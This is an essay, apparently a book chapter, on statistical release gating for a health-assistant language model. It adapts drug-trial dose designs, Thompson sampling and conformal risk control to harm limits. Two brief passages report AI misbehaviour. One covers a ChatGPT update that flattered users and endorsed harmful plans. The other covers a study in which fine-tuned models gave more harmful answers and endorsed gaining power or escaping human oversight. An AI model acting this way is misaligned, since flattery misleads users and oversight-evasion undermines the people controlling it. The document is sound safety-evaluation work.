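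Better statistics on the same measures would not have stopped this release. Users can enjoy flattery, so their approval was a bad proxy for a harm that works partly by pleasing them. A larger A/B test would probably have given OpenAI more confidence in the update, and a ramp guided by thumbs-up ratings could have expanded it faster. In its first account, OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

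A slower ramp might have helped, since OpenAI recognised the problem within about three days of starting the rollout and a pause at 5% of users would have limited exposure during that time. But the company might not have noticed so quickly with a twentieth of the feedback. A direct measure with a limit set beforehand would have been more reliable, such as the share of canary conversations in which the model endorses a harmful plan or a false belief.

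OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase for some releases and announce even subtle updates.

A rule for blocking a launch is harder to base on testers' impressions than on a harm rate. The health-assistant team could decide in advance that if two testers independently report the same concern, the candidate will stay at its current share of traffic until someone has defined the suspected harm and scored a sample of conversations for it. Some of these holds would prove unnecessary, but each would delay a possibly better assistant by only a few days, while C0 continued to serve everyone else.

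## Sharing traffic among the configurations that passed

C1, C2 and C3 have each served a small share of users without setting off the harm alarm. The team now has to decide how to divide further traffic among them and when to choose one. Cancer researchers face the same decision once they know which doses patients can tolerate, and they have designed several kinds of trial for it.

### Two-stage drug trials

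Yuan and Yin developed their design for a melanoma trial that combined three doses of one drug with two doses of another. The trial could enroll 80 patients, and the limit on the rate of severe side effects was 33%. Phase I enrolled the first 20 patients, starting at the lowest dose combination. After each result, a model updated the probability that the current combination was within the limit. If that probability was above 80%, the next patient got a more toxic combination, and if it was below 45%, a less toxic one.

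At the end of phase I, every combination with more than a 45% probability of being within the limit went on to phase II, which was three of the six. The design gave each of the other 60 patients a higher chance of getting the combinations that had worked better so far. It would close a combination if its probability of being within the limit fell below 45%, or if there was less than a 10% chance that its response rate exceeded 20%. The early results in phase II were misleading, since the eventual winner's share of patients fell before it rose. The winner's estimated response rate at the end was 36%.

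A 45% threshold is lenient, because a combination can advance even if it is more likely than not to be too toxic. Yuan and Yin simulated 1,000 trials in each of 12 scenarios. In one scenario, the strongest combination had the highest response rate but also a 45% rate of severe side effects, well over the limit. It got through phase I in 67.9% of trials and was the final choice in 18.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best tolerable combination. The design did much better when every combination had a toxicity rate of 50% or more. It selected none of them in 99.9% of trials and treated fewer than nine patients on average before stopping.

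Unsafe combinations get through mostly because there are only 20 patients for six combinations. A candidate that exceeded the health assistant's 2% limit by the same proportion would have a harm rate of about 2.7%. With 1,000 offline conversations and the Bonferroni cut-off, it would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing.

*An adaptive dose-finding design based on both safety and immunologic responses* (Chiuzan, Garrett-Mayer and Nishimura, 2018) uses a simpler safety rule that doesn't need a model of how toxicity varies across doses. The rule divides the likelihood of the results at an acceptable toxicity rate by their likelihood at an unacceptable one. In an example from Vanderbeek's software manual for the design, these rates are 15% and 40%, and three patients try each dose. The ratio is 2.8 if none of them has a severe side effect, 0.75 if one does and 0.2 if two do. The trial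 moves up a dose if the ratio is above a threshold, and otherwise stage two begins. With a threshold of 0.5, the trial would move up if at most one of the three patients had a severe side effect, but with a threshold of 2 it would move up only if none did.

In stage two, the trial randomises patients among the acceptable doses, favouring doses that produce a stronger immune response. The ratio test continues, and the trial permanently discards any dose that fails it. Chiuzan and colleagues compared this with a standard dose-finding design and report that theirs assigns more patients to the more effective doses and fewer to toxic or ineffective ones.

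BOIN12 considers benefit even while it is still looking for tolerable doses. It scores each patient's outcome with a small utility table, for which Sun and Li use these values:

| | No response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe side effect | 40 | 100 |
| Severe side effect | 0 | 60 |

The trial treats patients in groups of three. With a 30% toxicity limit, if 35.9% or more of the patients at the current dose have had severe side effects, the next group moves down a level. If 23.6% or fewer have, the next group gets whichever of the current dose and its two neighbours has the best utility ranking. Between these values, the same ranking applies, but the next higher dose is an option only while fewer than six patients have tried the current one. The design also eliminates a dose and every dose above it if there is more than a 95% probability that the dose is too toxic. If there is more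 than a 90% probability that too few patients respond to a dose, it eliminates only that dose. *BOIN12* (2020) points out that researchers can work out all these decisions in advance and print them as a table in the trial protocol. A team could do the same with its traffic rules, which would make it harder for anyone to change them to favour a particular configuration.

### What the comparison of designs found

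Sun and Li simulated 15 pairings of a phase I design with a phase II design, running 1,000 trials in each of nine scenarios. Phase I tested six doses on up to 45 patients. At most two doses advanced to phase II, where up to 40 patients received each one.

Considering benefit from the start helped most when the best dose was well below the highest tolerable one. In one such scenario, BOIN12 carried the best dose forward in 85.1% of trials, compared with 36.2% for BOIN, an otherwise similar design that uses only toxicity data. BOIN12 also carried a toxic dose forward in only 0.7% of trials, compared with 15.4% for BOIN. When the highest tolerable dose was the best, BOIN did slightly better (69.2% against 65.8%). BOIN12 took roughly twice as long because it had to wait for evidence of benefit. TITE-BOIN12, a version that uses partial follow-up, avoided much of that delay.

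Sun and Li recommend TITE-BOIN12 followed by a phase II design called TOP, which makes it harder to drop a dose early in the phase than late. An older design, TS, uses the same cut-off throughout and was quicker to reject doses in these simulations. The table averages Sun and Li's results for the two designs when used after TITE-BOIN12.

| Phase II design | Chose the best dose (six scenarios with an acceptable dose) | Chose some dose (three scenarios with no acceptable dose) |
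|---|---|---|
| TOP | 51.3% | 34.6% |
| TS | 42.6% | 8.5% |

The recommended pairing finds the best dose more often, but it also recommends a dose in about a third of trials where it should recommend none. Some of these doses were within the toxicity limit and narrowly missed the required response rate, so not all of these errors were dangerous. The health-assistant team can fall back on C0, so a rule closer to TS would suit the team better.

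Sun and Li's phase II splits patients equally between the two doses, so their results aren't evidence for or against shifting traffic towards the leading configuration.

### Turning results into traffic shares

Suppose C1, C2 and C3 have had 200 live conversations each and have resolved 120, 132 and 138 questions. The simplest adaptive rule gives each configuration a share of traffic proportional to its observed resolution rate. The rates here are 60%, 66% and 69%, so the shares would be 31%, 34% and 35%, which is close to an equal split. The shares also don't depend on the amount of data, so they would be the same after 20,000 conversations each if the rates didn't change.

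Thompson sampling gives each configuration a share of traffic equal to the probability that it is the best. From a flat prior, C3's resolution rate has a posterior centred on about 69%, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, and the other two have similar spreads. To estimate the probabilities, the team draws a random rate from each posterior many thousands of times and records which configuration has the highest rate each time. C1 is highest in about 1% of draws, C2 in 26% and C3 in 73%, so of the next 300 conversations, about 4 would go to C1, 77 to C2 and 219 to C3. If the observed rates were the same after 2,000 conversations with each configuration, C3's share would be about 98%.

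Yuan and Yin proposed a different calculation because an earlier method compared every arm with one fixed reference arm. If the reference is poor, all the others beat it almost certainly, and the method can't tell the good from the very good. Their moving reference works in rounds:

1. Calculate the average response rate of the arms that don't yet have a share.
2. For each of these arms, calculate the probability that it beats the average.
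3. Give the arm with the lowest probability a share in proportion to it, and remove that arm from the comparison.
4. Repeat with the remaining arms until each has a share.

For the assistant, the probabilities of beating the average are about 4% for C1, 64% for C2 and 93% for C3. C1 therefore gets 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64 + 0.93), or about 2%, of the traffic. C2 has a 26% chance of beating the average of itself and C3, so it gets 26% of the remaining traffic, and C3 gets the rest.

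| Rule | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to observed rate | 31% | 34% | 35% |
| Fixed reference (C1) | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| Moving reference | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 26% | 73% |

Thompson sampling and the moving reference give almost the same shares here, and Thompson sampling is easier to program. The fixed reference is clearly worse because its results depend on which arm is the reference. In Yuan and Yin's simulations with 100 patients and response rates of 10%, 30% and 60%, the moving reference assigned about 81 patients to the best arm, whichever arm came first. The fixed reference assigned 82 patients to the best arm when that arm was the reference, but only 43 when the worst arm was the reference.

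### Thompson sampling within the certified set

The team restricts the algorithm to the certified set, so any division of traffic stays within the 2% limit if the gate made no mistakes. The procedure for each round is as follows:

1. Reserve a fixed share of users for C0, and assign them at random.
2. Calculate the probability that each surviving candidate is the most useful, and divide the remaining new users accordingly. Existing users keep the configuration they already have.
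3. Record which questions the candidates resolved, and score the conversations for harm.
4. Run the sequential harm test on each candidate. If a candidate fails, move all its users to C0 and never give it traffic again.
5. Update the probabilities and start the next round.

The harm test must be able to override the usefulness results. Suppose 5 of C3's first 200 conversations were seriously misleading, which wasn't enough to stop it. C3 then gets 73% of the experiment's traffic because it resolves the most questions. At its 500th conversation, the number of seriously misleading ones reaches 19, and the evidence for a 4% harm rate over a 2% one passes the 19 to 1 threshold that the team set for Wald's test. The team removes C3, even though it is still the most useful candidate. C3 may have passed its offline test because the mix of questions was unrepresentative.

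Adaptive allocation let the team learn sooner that C3, its leading candidate, was unsafe. C3 needed 300 more conversations to reach its 500th. The experiment took about 410 conversations in total to supply them, and would have taken 900 with equal shares. The same number of people used C3 in either case.

The drawback is that unpopular candidates get very little safety testing. With C3 gone, Thompson sampling would give C2 89% of the traffic and C1 11%, based on the existing results. But C2 has had only about 300 live conversations, and the harm test needs about 330 on average to stop a candidate with a 4% harm rate. The team should therefore send C3's users back to C0 and raise C2's traffic no faster than the ramp allows, whatever share Thompson sampling assigns.

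Without a rule against readmitting candidates, an unsafe candidate could return whenever its record improved, until a run of good luck kept it in. The rule can also exclude a safe candidate that was unlucky, which may have happened to C3. A repaired C3 can start again as a new candidate.

The team doesn't need to update the shares after every conversation. Yuan and Yin simulated trials in which a response took three months to assess and two patients joined each month. In one scenario, a trial that updated after every patient lasted about 160 months and assigned an average of 21.0 patients to the best combination. Updating after every six patients shortened the trial to 42 months and assigned 20.7 patients to that combination. Updating after every 30 saved no more time and lowered the average to 19.1. If a question counts as resolved only when the user doesn't ask it again within a week, updating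 daily or weekly should send only slightly less traffic to the best configuration than updating after every conversation.

There appears to be no published live trial of this whole procedure on a language model.

### What the team wants to learn

Thompson sampling is designed to serve the people who use the system during the experiment. A team might care more about identifying the best safe configuration with a stated level of confidence, or about accurately estimating how much the configurations differ. These goals require dividing traffic differently.

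The table shows what the team gets from the next 3,000 conversations if it holds the traffic shares fixed after each candidate has had 200, assuming the true resolution rates are the observed ones. The last two columns give the standard error of each difference in percentage points and include each candidate's first 200 conversations.

| Allocation | Questions resolved | C3 minus C2 | C3 minus C1 |
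|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 1,950 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Half to C2, half to C3 | 2,025 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Thompson shares (1%, 26%, 73%) | 2,044 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The system resolves the most questions under the Thompson shares. Splitting the traffic between the two leaders is best for finding out which is better, and equal shares are best for measuring how far C1 is behind. A team that wants to know what doubling the reasoning budget achieves needs to measure that gap, even though it does not intend to choose C1.

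*Trial to evaluate the immunogenicity and safety* describes a melanoma vaccine trial that used an adaptive design to treat as many participants as possible with the best combination. According to its study plan, the trial was not designed to make definitive comparisons between arms. But because it tested two additions to the vaccine in four arms, the researchers could still pool the arms in pairs for a preliminary look at each addition's effect. A team could do the same with a prompt change and a tool permission if all four combinations had passed safety screening.

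Identifying the best configuration with confidence can take much more traffic than the first results suggest. C3 leads C2 by three percentage points. If that is the true gap and the team compares them once, it would need about 1,300 conversations with each for a 50% chance of being 95% confident that C3 is better, and about 4,200 each for a 90% chance. Thompson sampling gathers evidence about C2 more slowly as it approaches this goal, because once C3 has a 95% probability of being best, C2 gets only 5% of the traffic. A common remedy is to send about half the traffic to the leader and half to its strongest challenger until the team can identify the best configuration with confidence.

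### Finding the best option that is also safe

The team wants the most useful configuration within the harm limit, which is harder to find than the most useful one overall. The team can rule out a candidate by showing that it is either unsafe or less useful than some safe candidate. When harm and usefulness can be tested separately, the team can choose whichever approach requires less testing for each candidate.

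Suppose C5's true harm rate is 1.8%, just within the limit. Even if the team tested C5 alone, it would need about 13,000 conversations for an even chance of certifying it. If a few hundred conversations show that C5 is clearly less useful than C2, which has already passed, the team can drop C5 without determining whether it is safe. But if C6 is the most useful candidate, no usefulness test can eliminate it, so the team has to test it for harm. If its true harm rate is 2.5%, about 2,100 conversations would give an even chance of showing that it is over the limit.

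This suggests that the team should first test the safety of the candidate that currently looks most useful. If it fails, the team moves to the next most useful. If it passes, the team tests only whether any remaining candidate could be more useful, and checks the safety of those that could. For the final answer to be right 95% of the time, the chances of the two kinds of error must add up to no more than 5%, for example 2.5% for certifying an unsafe candidate and 2.5% for choosing a less useful one. The team also needs sequential tests, because it uses the results so far to decide what to test next.

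The method fits offline testing best, because testing a candidate's usefulness before its safety in live traffic would expose users to a configuration not yet tested for safety. Offline usefulness scores are less reliable than live ones, since no real user reports whether an answer helped. The team should therefore drop a candidate on those scores only when it is far behind.

### Problems with adaptive allocation

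Because adaptive allocation changes each configuration's share of traffic during an experiment, Simpson's paradox can make equally good configurations look different. Suppose C2 and C3 both resolve 70% of questions in an ordinary week and 50% during a flu outbreak, when the questions are harder. The experiment has 1,000 conversations a week, split evenly in the ordinary week. C3 happens to do slightly better in some early results, so the algorithm gives it 80% of the conversations in the outbreak week.

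| | Ordinary week | Outbreak week | Both weeks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 350 of 500 | 100 of 200 | 64% |
| C3 | 350 of 500 | 400 of 800 | 58% |

C3 now appears six points worse only because it served more people in the hard week. If questions had become easier instead, C3 would have appeared better than C2, and the algorithm would have given it still more traffic.

Even without such changes, the averages are biased. Suppose C1 resolves 60% of questions in the long run. If it does worse than that in its first 200 conversations, the algorithm gives it no more traffic, and if it does better, the algorithm gives it another 1,800 conversations. C1's final observed rate will average about 58.8%, more than a percentage point too low, because later conversations dilute a lucky start but not an unlucky one. The eventual winner's observed rate may instead be too high, because the team chooses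 it partly because luck raised that rate.

Adaptive allocation also offers little when there are few options. In the earlier table, the Thompson shares resolved 94 more questions out of 3,000 than equal thirds did, but only 19 more than dropping C1 and splitting the rest evenly. The final choice matters far more, because at 20,000 conversations a day, choosing a configuration with a resolution rate three percentage points lower means 600 fewer resolved questions every day. Gaining 94 during the test would not justify using an algorithm that makes a wrong choice more likely.

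There are partial answers to each of these problems. A fixed share for C0 throughout the experiment shows when conditions change, because C0's own results will change too. The team can also correct the averages for the shares in force at the time:

corrected rate = (1 / all conversations in the experiment) × sum over the configuration's resolved questions of (1 / its share when the question came in)

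In the flu example, this gives (350 / 0.5 + 400 / 0.8) / 2,000 = 60% for C3 and (350 / 0.5 + 100 / 0.2) / 2,000 = 60% for C2, so the false difference disappears. The correction works because the team knows the shares exactly. It also removes the bias from unlucky starts, as long as no configuration's share falls to zero.

A configuration's corrected rate is erratic when its share of traffic is very small. If C1 has 1% of the traffic, each question it resolves counts as 100, and after 3,000 conversations the standard error of its corrected rate is about 14 percentage points. With a 10% share, it is about 4 points. A minimum share of 10% for every safe candidate is therefore a reasonable precaution. Raising C1's share from 1% to 10% by taking traffic from C3 would mean about 24 fewer resolved questions in 3,000 conversations.

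Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the amount of data doesn't depend on the results, so they can mislead when an algorithm uses past results to decide which candidate gets the next conversation. The intervals in the last section that remain valid under continuous monitoring also remain valid in this case, though they are wider. They assume that the candidate's true rate stays the same, so the team also needs the fixed C0 share.

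With three candidates and plenty of traffic, I expect most of the benefit to come from dropping any that are clearly worse and splitting traffic evenly among the rest.

Thompson sampling is more useful to a team with 30 certified prompts, because an equal split would send nearly all its users to prompts the team will never adopt.

### When usefulness selects the filter's mistakes

Every safety filter makes some mistakes, and choosing the most useful candidate that passes can make those mistakes matter much more. Suppose a team screens 100 prompts, of which 80 are safe and 20 are just over the safety limit. Half of the safe prompts pass, and each unsafe one has a 5% chance of passing. On average, 40 safe prompts and one unsafe prompt pass.

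If usefulness is unrelated to harm, the team's final choice will be unsafe only about 2% of the time. But the two may be related. A prompt that encourages bold answers, for example, may be both more useful and more harmful. In the extreme case where every unsafe prompt is more useful than every safe one, the team will choose an unsafe prompt whenever at least one passes the screening, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

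Yuan and Yin's simulations contain a milder version of this. The combination with a 45% rate of severe side effects also had the highest response rate, so phase II tended to favour it whenever it passed phase I. The continued toxicity checks removed it in some trials, but an average of 15 of the 80 patients still received it.

Controlling the family-wise error rate at 5% solves the statistical part of the problem, because the guarantee covers whichever prompt the team picks. A team that has used a looser filter can instead test its final choice once more, alone and on fresh conversations. In the extreme case above, an unsafe winner would have a 5% chance of passing again, which would reduce the 64% to about 3%. If the winner fails, the team should return to C0, because testing the other prompts in turn until one passes would raise the chance of accepting an unsafe one again.

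Neither remedy helps if the filter makes the same mistake every time. For example, if the automatic judge tends to miss errors in confident answers, configurations that answer confidently will pass too easily, and users may also find them more helpful. Retesting with the same judge would repeat the error, so the final test needs human labels.

### A limit for each candidate or for the mixture

So far, every candidate has had to meet the 2% limit by itself. An operator could instead apply the limit to all the traffic together:

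sum over configurations of (traffic share × harm rate) ≤ 2%

Limiting the harm rate of the mixture instead of each candidate can allow more useful combinations. Suppose C1 has a harm rate of 0.4% and resolves 60% of questions, while C6 has a harm rate of 2.5% and resolves 80%. A limit on each candidate excludes C6, but a limit on the mixture allows C6 up to 76% of the traffic if C1 takes the rest. At that split, they resolve about 75% of questions, more than C2 or C3 does. Someone who cares only about the total number of people harmed has a good argument for the mixture, since it causes no more harm than a single configuration at the limit.

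The objection is that each user's risk depends on the configuration they get, not on the average. If the team assigns configurations by user, 76% of users will face a 2.5% risk in every conversation so that the others can have a much safer assistant. Assigning configurations by conversation would spread the risk evenly, but would give up the advantages of keeping each user on one configuration.

The most useful mixture will also usually have a total harm rate exactly at the limit, which leaves no margin for error. If C6's true harm rate is 3% instead of 2.5%, the total rises to about 2.4%. Any change in the shares can push the total over the limit, so Thompson sampling would need a new safety calculation in each round. The algorithm can change the shares without that calculation when each candidate meets the limit on its own.

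An operator can use both limits. A limit on each candidate protects the individual user and is the better choice for preventing grave harm. A lower limit on the mixture, such as 1%, can then hold down the total amount of less serious harm across all users.

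## When harm does not rise steadily with a setting

C1 and C2 have two and four times C0's reasoning budget, and both passed the safety gate. If the team now wants to try three times C0's budget, it might assume that this is safe too, because it lies between two budgets that passed, and release it without a test.

This assumes that harm is monotone in the reasoning budget, meaning that it never falls as the budget rises, so a triple budget can't be more harmful than a quadruple one. With ten budgets, this assumption would let the team test one near the middle, narrow the search to the higher or lower ones depending on the result, and repeat. The team would need at most four tests to find the highest safe budget, and could treat every lower one as safe without testing it.

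### Climbing from a safe level

Drug trials rely on the same assumption when they start at a low dose, raise it, and stop at the first dose that is too toxic. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) turns this approach into an algorithm with a guarantee. Given several drugs, each with a known safe starting dose, the algorithm looks for the one that works best at its highest safe dose. For the health assistant, the drugs could correspond to three prompts and the dose to the reasoning budget.

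The algorithm needs to know in advance how steeply harm can rise. Suppose the team rescales the budget so that each unit adds at most one percentage point of harm. After measuring the harm rate at one level, the algorithm moves to

next level = current level + limit − measured harm rate − measurement error

Suppose the limit on the harm rate is 2%, the rate can rise by at most 1 percentage point per unit of the setting, and measurements are off by at most 0.2 points. If the measured rate at level 0 is 1.0%, the true rate is at most 1.2%, so the setting can move to 0.8 without the rate exceeding 2%. If the measured rate at 0.8 is 1.3%, the true rate there is at most 1.5%, so the next level is 1.3.

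As the harm rate approaches the limit, the steps get smaller and the algorithm has to measure the rate more precisely. When the rate is about 1.5%, measuring it with a 95% margin of error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 14,000 conversations, and reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 57,000.

To rule out a prompt, the algorithm also has to find a budget that puts harm just over the limit. It may test budgets that exceed the limit by up to a chosen tolerance, such as 0.5 points. If harm and usefulness both rise with the budget, the prompt can't be more useful at any safe budget than it is at this one. The algorithm drops the prompt if another one has already been more useful than that at a safe budget.

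The algorithm is guaranteed, with a probability the team chooses, to find the best prompt and never to test a budget that exceeds the limit by more than the tolerance. A smaller tolerance requires more data, and part of the amount required quadruples when the tolerance halves. Because some tests may exceed the limit, an operator should run the algorithm offline.

Wang and colleagues simulated trials with 3 to 20 drugs. Their algorithm always found the best drug, never tested an unsafe dose, and needed about half as many measurements as an earlier method called SafeOpt. However, the simulated toxicity rose smoothly with the dose, which is the case the algorithm is designed for, so the results don't show how well it works when toxicity doesn't rise this way.

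### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose a setting has four levels and the limit is 2%.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.2% | 1% | Climb until a level fails | Stops at level 2 and misses two safe levels |
| 1% | 1.2% | 5% | 1% | Test only levels 1 and 4 | Approves level 3 without testing it |

In the first row, the team loses any extra usefulness levels 3 and 4 would have offered. The mistake in the second row is worse, because if level 3 served all 20,000 of the assistant's daily conversations, about 1,000 would be seriously misleading, and the limit is 400.

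Wang and colleagues' algorithm would avoid the second mistake because it tests each level it moves to and relies only on the maximum slope to keep each step safe. That holds even if harm rises and then falls. But its rule for dropping prompts works only if harm never falls as the budget rises. If a prompt becomes safe again at a much higher budget, it may be more useful there than just above the limit, so the algorithm could drop the best prompt.

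### What happened as a model got more training

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A VIRTUOUS AI IS AN EXISTENTIAL RISK*, took a small language model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral that they had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 500 or 1,000 examples. Half of the examples were ordinary helpful answers, and the other half were answers that a larger model had rewritten to follow a constitution, a written set of principles. The three constitutions described a virtuous agent, a subordinate that defers to humans, and a generic assistant.

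They then tested each model on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and asked whether it agreed with 779 statements about things like gaining power or escaping human oversight.

| Measure | Constitution | No added examples | 500 added | 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Virtuous | 3.8% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| Harmful answers | Subordinate | 3.8% | 26.2% | 21.7% |
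| Harmful answers | Generic | 3.8% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky views endorsed | Virtuous | 32.3% | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| Risky views endorsed | Subordinate | 32.3% | 21.7% | 14.6% |
| Risky views endorsed | Generic | 32.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% |

The first row gives only partial evidence of the rise and fall that would make a climbing rule fail. The rise from 3.8% to 9.6% was significant (p = 0.017), but the fall to 6.2% was not (p = 0.237), and neither was the overall trend (p = 0.268). The harm rate may have risen and then levelled off. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9.6% to 6.2% would have required about 1,000 requests per model.

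The significance tests also cover only the chance variation between requests. Training the same model again on the same examples could give a somewhat different harm rate, and the tests don't account for that.

The added helpful answers probably don't explain the rise by themselves, because the generic model received the same proportion of them and its harm rate barely changed. This suggests that an operator can't predict the effect of more safety training from the number of examples alone.

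In one clearly monotone result, the subordinate model endorsed fewer risky views with each addition, and both decreases were significant. But its rate of harmful answers rose sharply over the same additions, perhaps because a model that defers to people also defers to those with bad intentions. A setting can therefore steadily reduce one harm while increasing another, so a team has to justify the monotone assumption separately for each harm it measures.

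The results on reasoning budgets conflict too, and Latif and colleagues compared only "on" with "off", which can't reveal a dangerous level in between.

### Testing every level

The most dependable remedy is to treat each level as a separate candidate. Learn-then-test does not need the levels to be ordered, so its guarantee holds however harm varies between them. With four levels, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05 / 4, or 0.0125. If the team runs 1,000 conversations at each level, a level with a true harm rate of 1% has a 58% chance of passing. With 2,000 conversations, the chance is about 92%.

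The four tests would take 8,000 conversations. If harm could only rise with the level, the team could test level 4 alone with 2,000 conversations, and a pass would certify all four levels. The extra 6,000 conversations are probably a small burden in an offline test with an automatic judge. Testing every level takes much more work when a setting has a hundred levels, or when experts have to score every conversation.

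### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing one level out of many. It sets a threshold so that the expected harm in the next conversation is within the limit. Suppose the assistant has a filter with adjustable strictness, and the team has scored 1,000 conversations at every level. For harm scores between 0 and 1, the original rule, which Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restates, chooses the loosest level that satisfies

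(total harm in the n test conversations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible harm in the next conversation. With a 2% limit, the rule accepts a level if at most 19 of 1,000 conversations are harmful. Learn-then-test would allow at most 12 harmful conversations, even with only one candidate.

Conformal risk control is more lenient because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average harm over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of level. The harm rate at the chosen level can exceed 2% in nearly half of those repetitions, as long as it is low enough in the others to keep the average within the limit.

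The original proof compares the rule with an imaginary one that also knows the harm in the next conversation:

1. The imaginary rule picks the loosest level at which the average harm over all n + 1 conversations is within the limit.
2. The next conversation comes from the same population as the others, so its expected harm under the imaginary rule is within the limit too.
3. The real rule assumes the worst about the next conversation, so it never picks a looser level than the imaginary rule does.
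4. If a stricter level never causes more harm, the real rule's choice is at least as safe as the imaginary one's.

The fourth step requires harm to be monotone in every conversation, which is a stronger condition than a steadily falling average. The proof fails if a stricter filter removes a correct warning from even one conversation.

Changing the unit in which harm is measured can also break the steady relationship between harm and a setting. Suppose the assistant answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. At a low threshold, it answers all 1,000 questions and misleads 20 people. At a higher one, it answers 400 and misleads 10. Raising the threshold lowers the harm rate per question from 2% to 1%, but raises the rate per answer from 2% to 2.5%. Angelopoulos treats this kind of abstention as one of the main uses for a version of the method that doesn't require monotone harm.

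### Two extensions and what they cost

Angelopoulos replaces the monotone assumption with stability. A rule is stable if leaving one conversation out of the data hardly changes the expected harm of its choice. If leaving one out raises that harm by at most β, the team can compensate by aiming for β below the harm limit.

How large β is depends on the shape of the harm curve. For harm scores that change smoothly with the setting, Angelopoulos derives

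β = L / (s × (n + 1))

L is the maximum rate at which the harm in any conversation can change, and s is the slope of the average harm where it crosses the limit. A steep crossing makes the choice stable. If the average harm is close to the limit at two distant levels, a single conversation can switch the choice from one to the other, and the formula doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to yes-or-no harm, which jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing smoothly. Angelopoulos gives a more general bound for such cases, which adds 6.3 percentage points to the limit with four levels and 1,000 conversations.

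Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, instead calculate how much the search over levels can add to the expected harm. For m levels and harm scores between 0 and 1, the excess is at most

√(ln(2m) / (2n)) + 1 / (2 × √(2n × ln(2m)))

With four levels and 1,000 conversations, the excess is 4.0 points, so the guarantee for a 2% limit would allow an average harm rate of 6%. The number of conversations affects the excess much more than the number of levels does. Going from four levels to a hundred raises it only to 5.6 points, while keeping four levels and running about 16,000 conversations reduces it to one point. The team could then set the limit at 1% and be sure of an average harm rate of at most 2%, provided that the strictest level has a true harm rate of at most 1%.

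These figures are large because the formula allows for the most variable harm scores possible. Aldirawi and colleagues also derive a version that uses the observed variance, which should suit a 2% limit much better. But some excess is unavoidable with this rule. Suppose every level except the strictest has a true harm rate of 3%, and their results are independent. Each of these levels has about a 2% chance of showing 19 or fewer harmful conversations in 1,000. The rule then picks an unsafe level about 6% of the time if there are three of them, and 87% of the time if there are a hundred. With a hundred, the average harm rate of the level it picks is 2.6%.

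Aldirawi and colleagues tested several versions of the rule on software that finds objects in photographs. They used 2,500 images to choose among 200 thresholds, with a target loss of 0.33, and repeated the process on 3,000 random splits of the data. The loss exceeded the target on about 48% of splits with the original rule and about 45% with the stability-based version. Both rates are compatible with a guarantee about average loss, but an operator that deploys one configuration might find them unacceptable. With their own version, which subtracts the excess from the target, the loss exceeded 0.33 on about 1% of splits. This version achieved the lower rate by returning more detections per image, an average of 8.7 compared with 5.1 for the original rule.

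The exact guarantee probably doesn't cover that result, because it requires the expected loss at the last threshold on the list to be below the adjusted target of about 0.29. The measured loss there was about 0.32.

An older remedy scores each conversation at a given level by the worst harm at that level or any stricter one. The adjusted harm then never falls as the setting loosens, so the original proof applies. But one bad level near the safe end makes every looser level look at least as bad. In the photograph experiment, this method exceeded the target on about 2% of splits and returned 12.6 detections per image.

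### Models that assume no curve

Some drug trials use a Bayesian method that places no restriction on how toxicity changes with dose. It treats the choice of dose as a choice among models and updates the probability of each as results arrive.

A small example shows how much the restriction matters. Suppose each of four levels is either safe, with a harm rate of 1%, or unsafe, with a rate of 3%. There are 16 possible patterns. If harm can't fall as the level rises, only 5 remain, from "all safe" to "all unsafe". Both with and without the restriction, the allowed patterns start with equal probabilities. The table shows the updated probabilities after 300 conversations at each level.

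| Level | Harmful in 300 | Probability safe, any pattern allowed | Probability safe, harm can only rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 98% |
| 2 | 9 | 2% | 62% |
| 3 | 4 | 84% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 94% | 57% |

With the restriction, level 2 seems more likely to be safe than not, even though it had three times as many harmful conversations as level 1. The good results at levels 3 and 4 raise the probability that level 2 is safe, because if it were unsafe, they would be too. For the same reason, the bad result at level 2 makes the safety of level 4 look doubtful.

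Allowing every pattern avoids both errors, but the estimate for each level then depends only on that level's 300 conversations. A team can share data between neighbouring levels by giving more prior probability to patterns in which they agree, but a strong preference for agreement could again hide a single bad level. The results are also posterior probabilities, not controlled error rates, so a 94% probability that a level is safe is not equivalent to passing a 5% test.

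### Smooth surrogate models

SafeOpt uses a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts harm at untested levels from results at tested ones. In Wang and colleagues' drug simulations, SafeOpt used a smooth surrogate and considered 50 evenly spaced doses of each drug. It never tested an unsafe dose, but it became slow with more than 5,000 measurements.

A smooth surrogate can fit a harm rate that rises and then falls, but it assumes that neighbouring levels have similar rates. Suppose the assistant's answers are complete with a reasoning budget of 2,000 words, but at 1,900 the reasoning often runs out before the assistant reaches a warning. If the team tests budgets of 1,000 and 3,000 and finds a 1% harm rate at both, a smooth curve will predict about 1% at 1,900, however high the real rate is. Wang and colleagues' climbing algorithm has the same weakness, because a sudden jump exceeds any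 slope limit the team is likely to have set.

More tests help only if they fall close to the jump in harm. So the team should look for where the system's behaviour changes abruptly, such as the point at which it cuts off an answer or a filter begins to allow a new category of question, and test on both sides of each change.

### Combinations of settings

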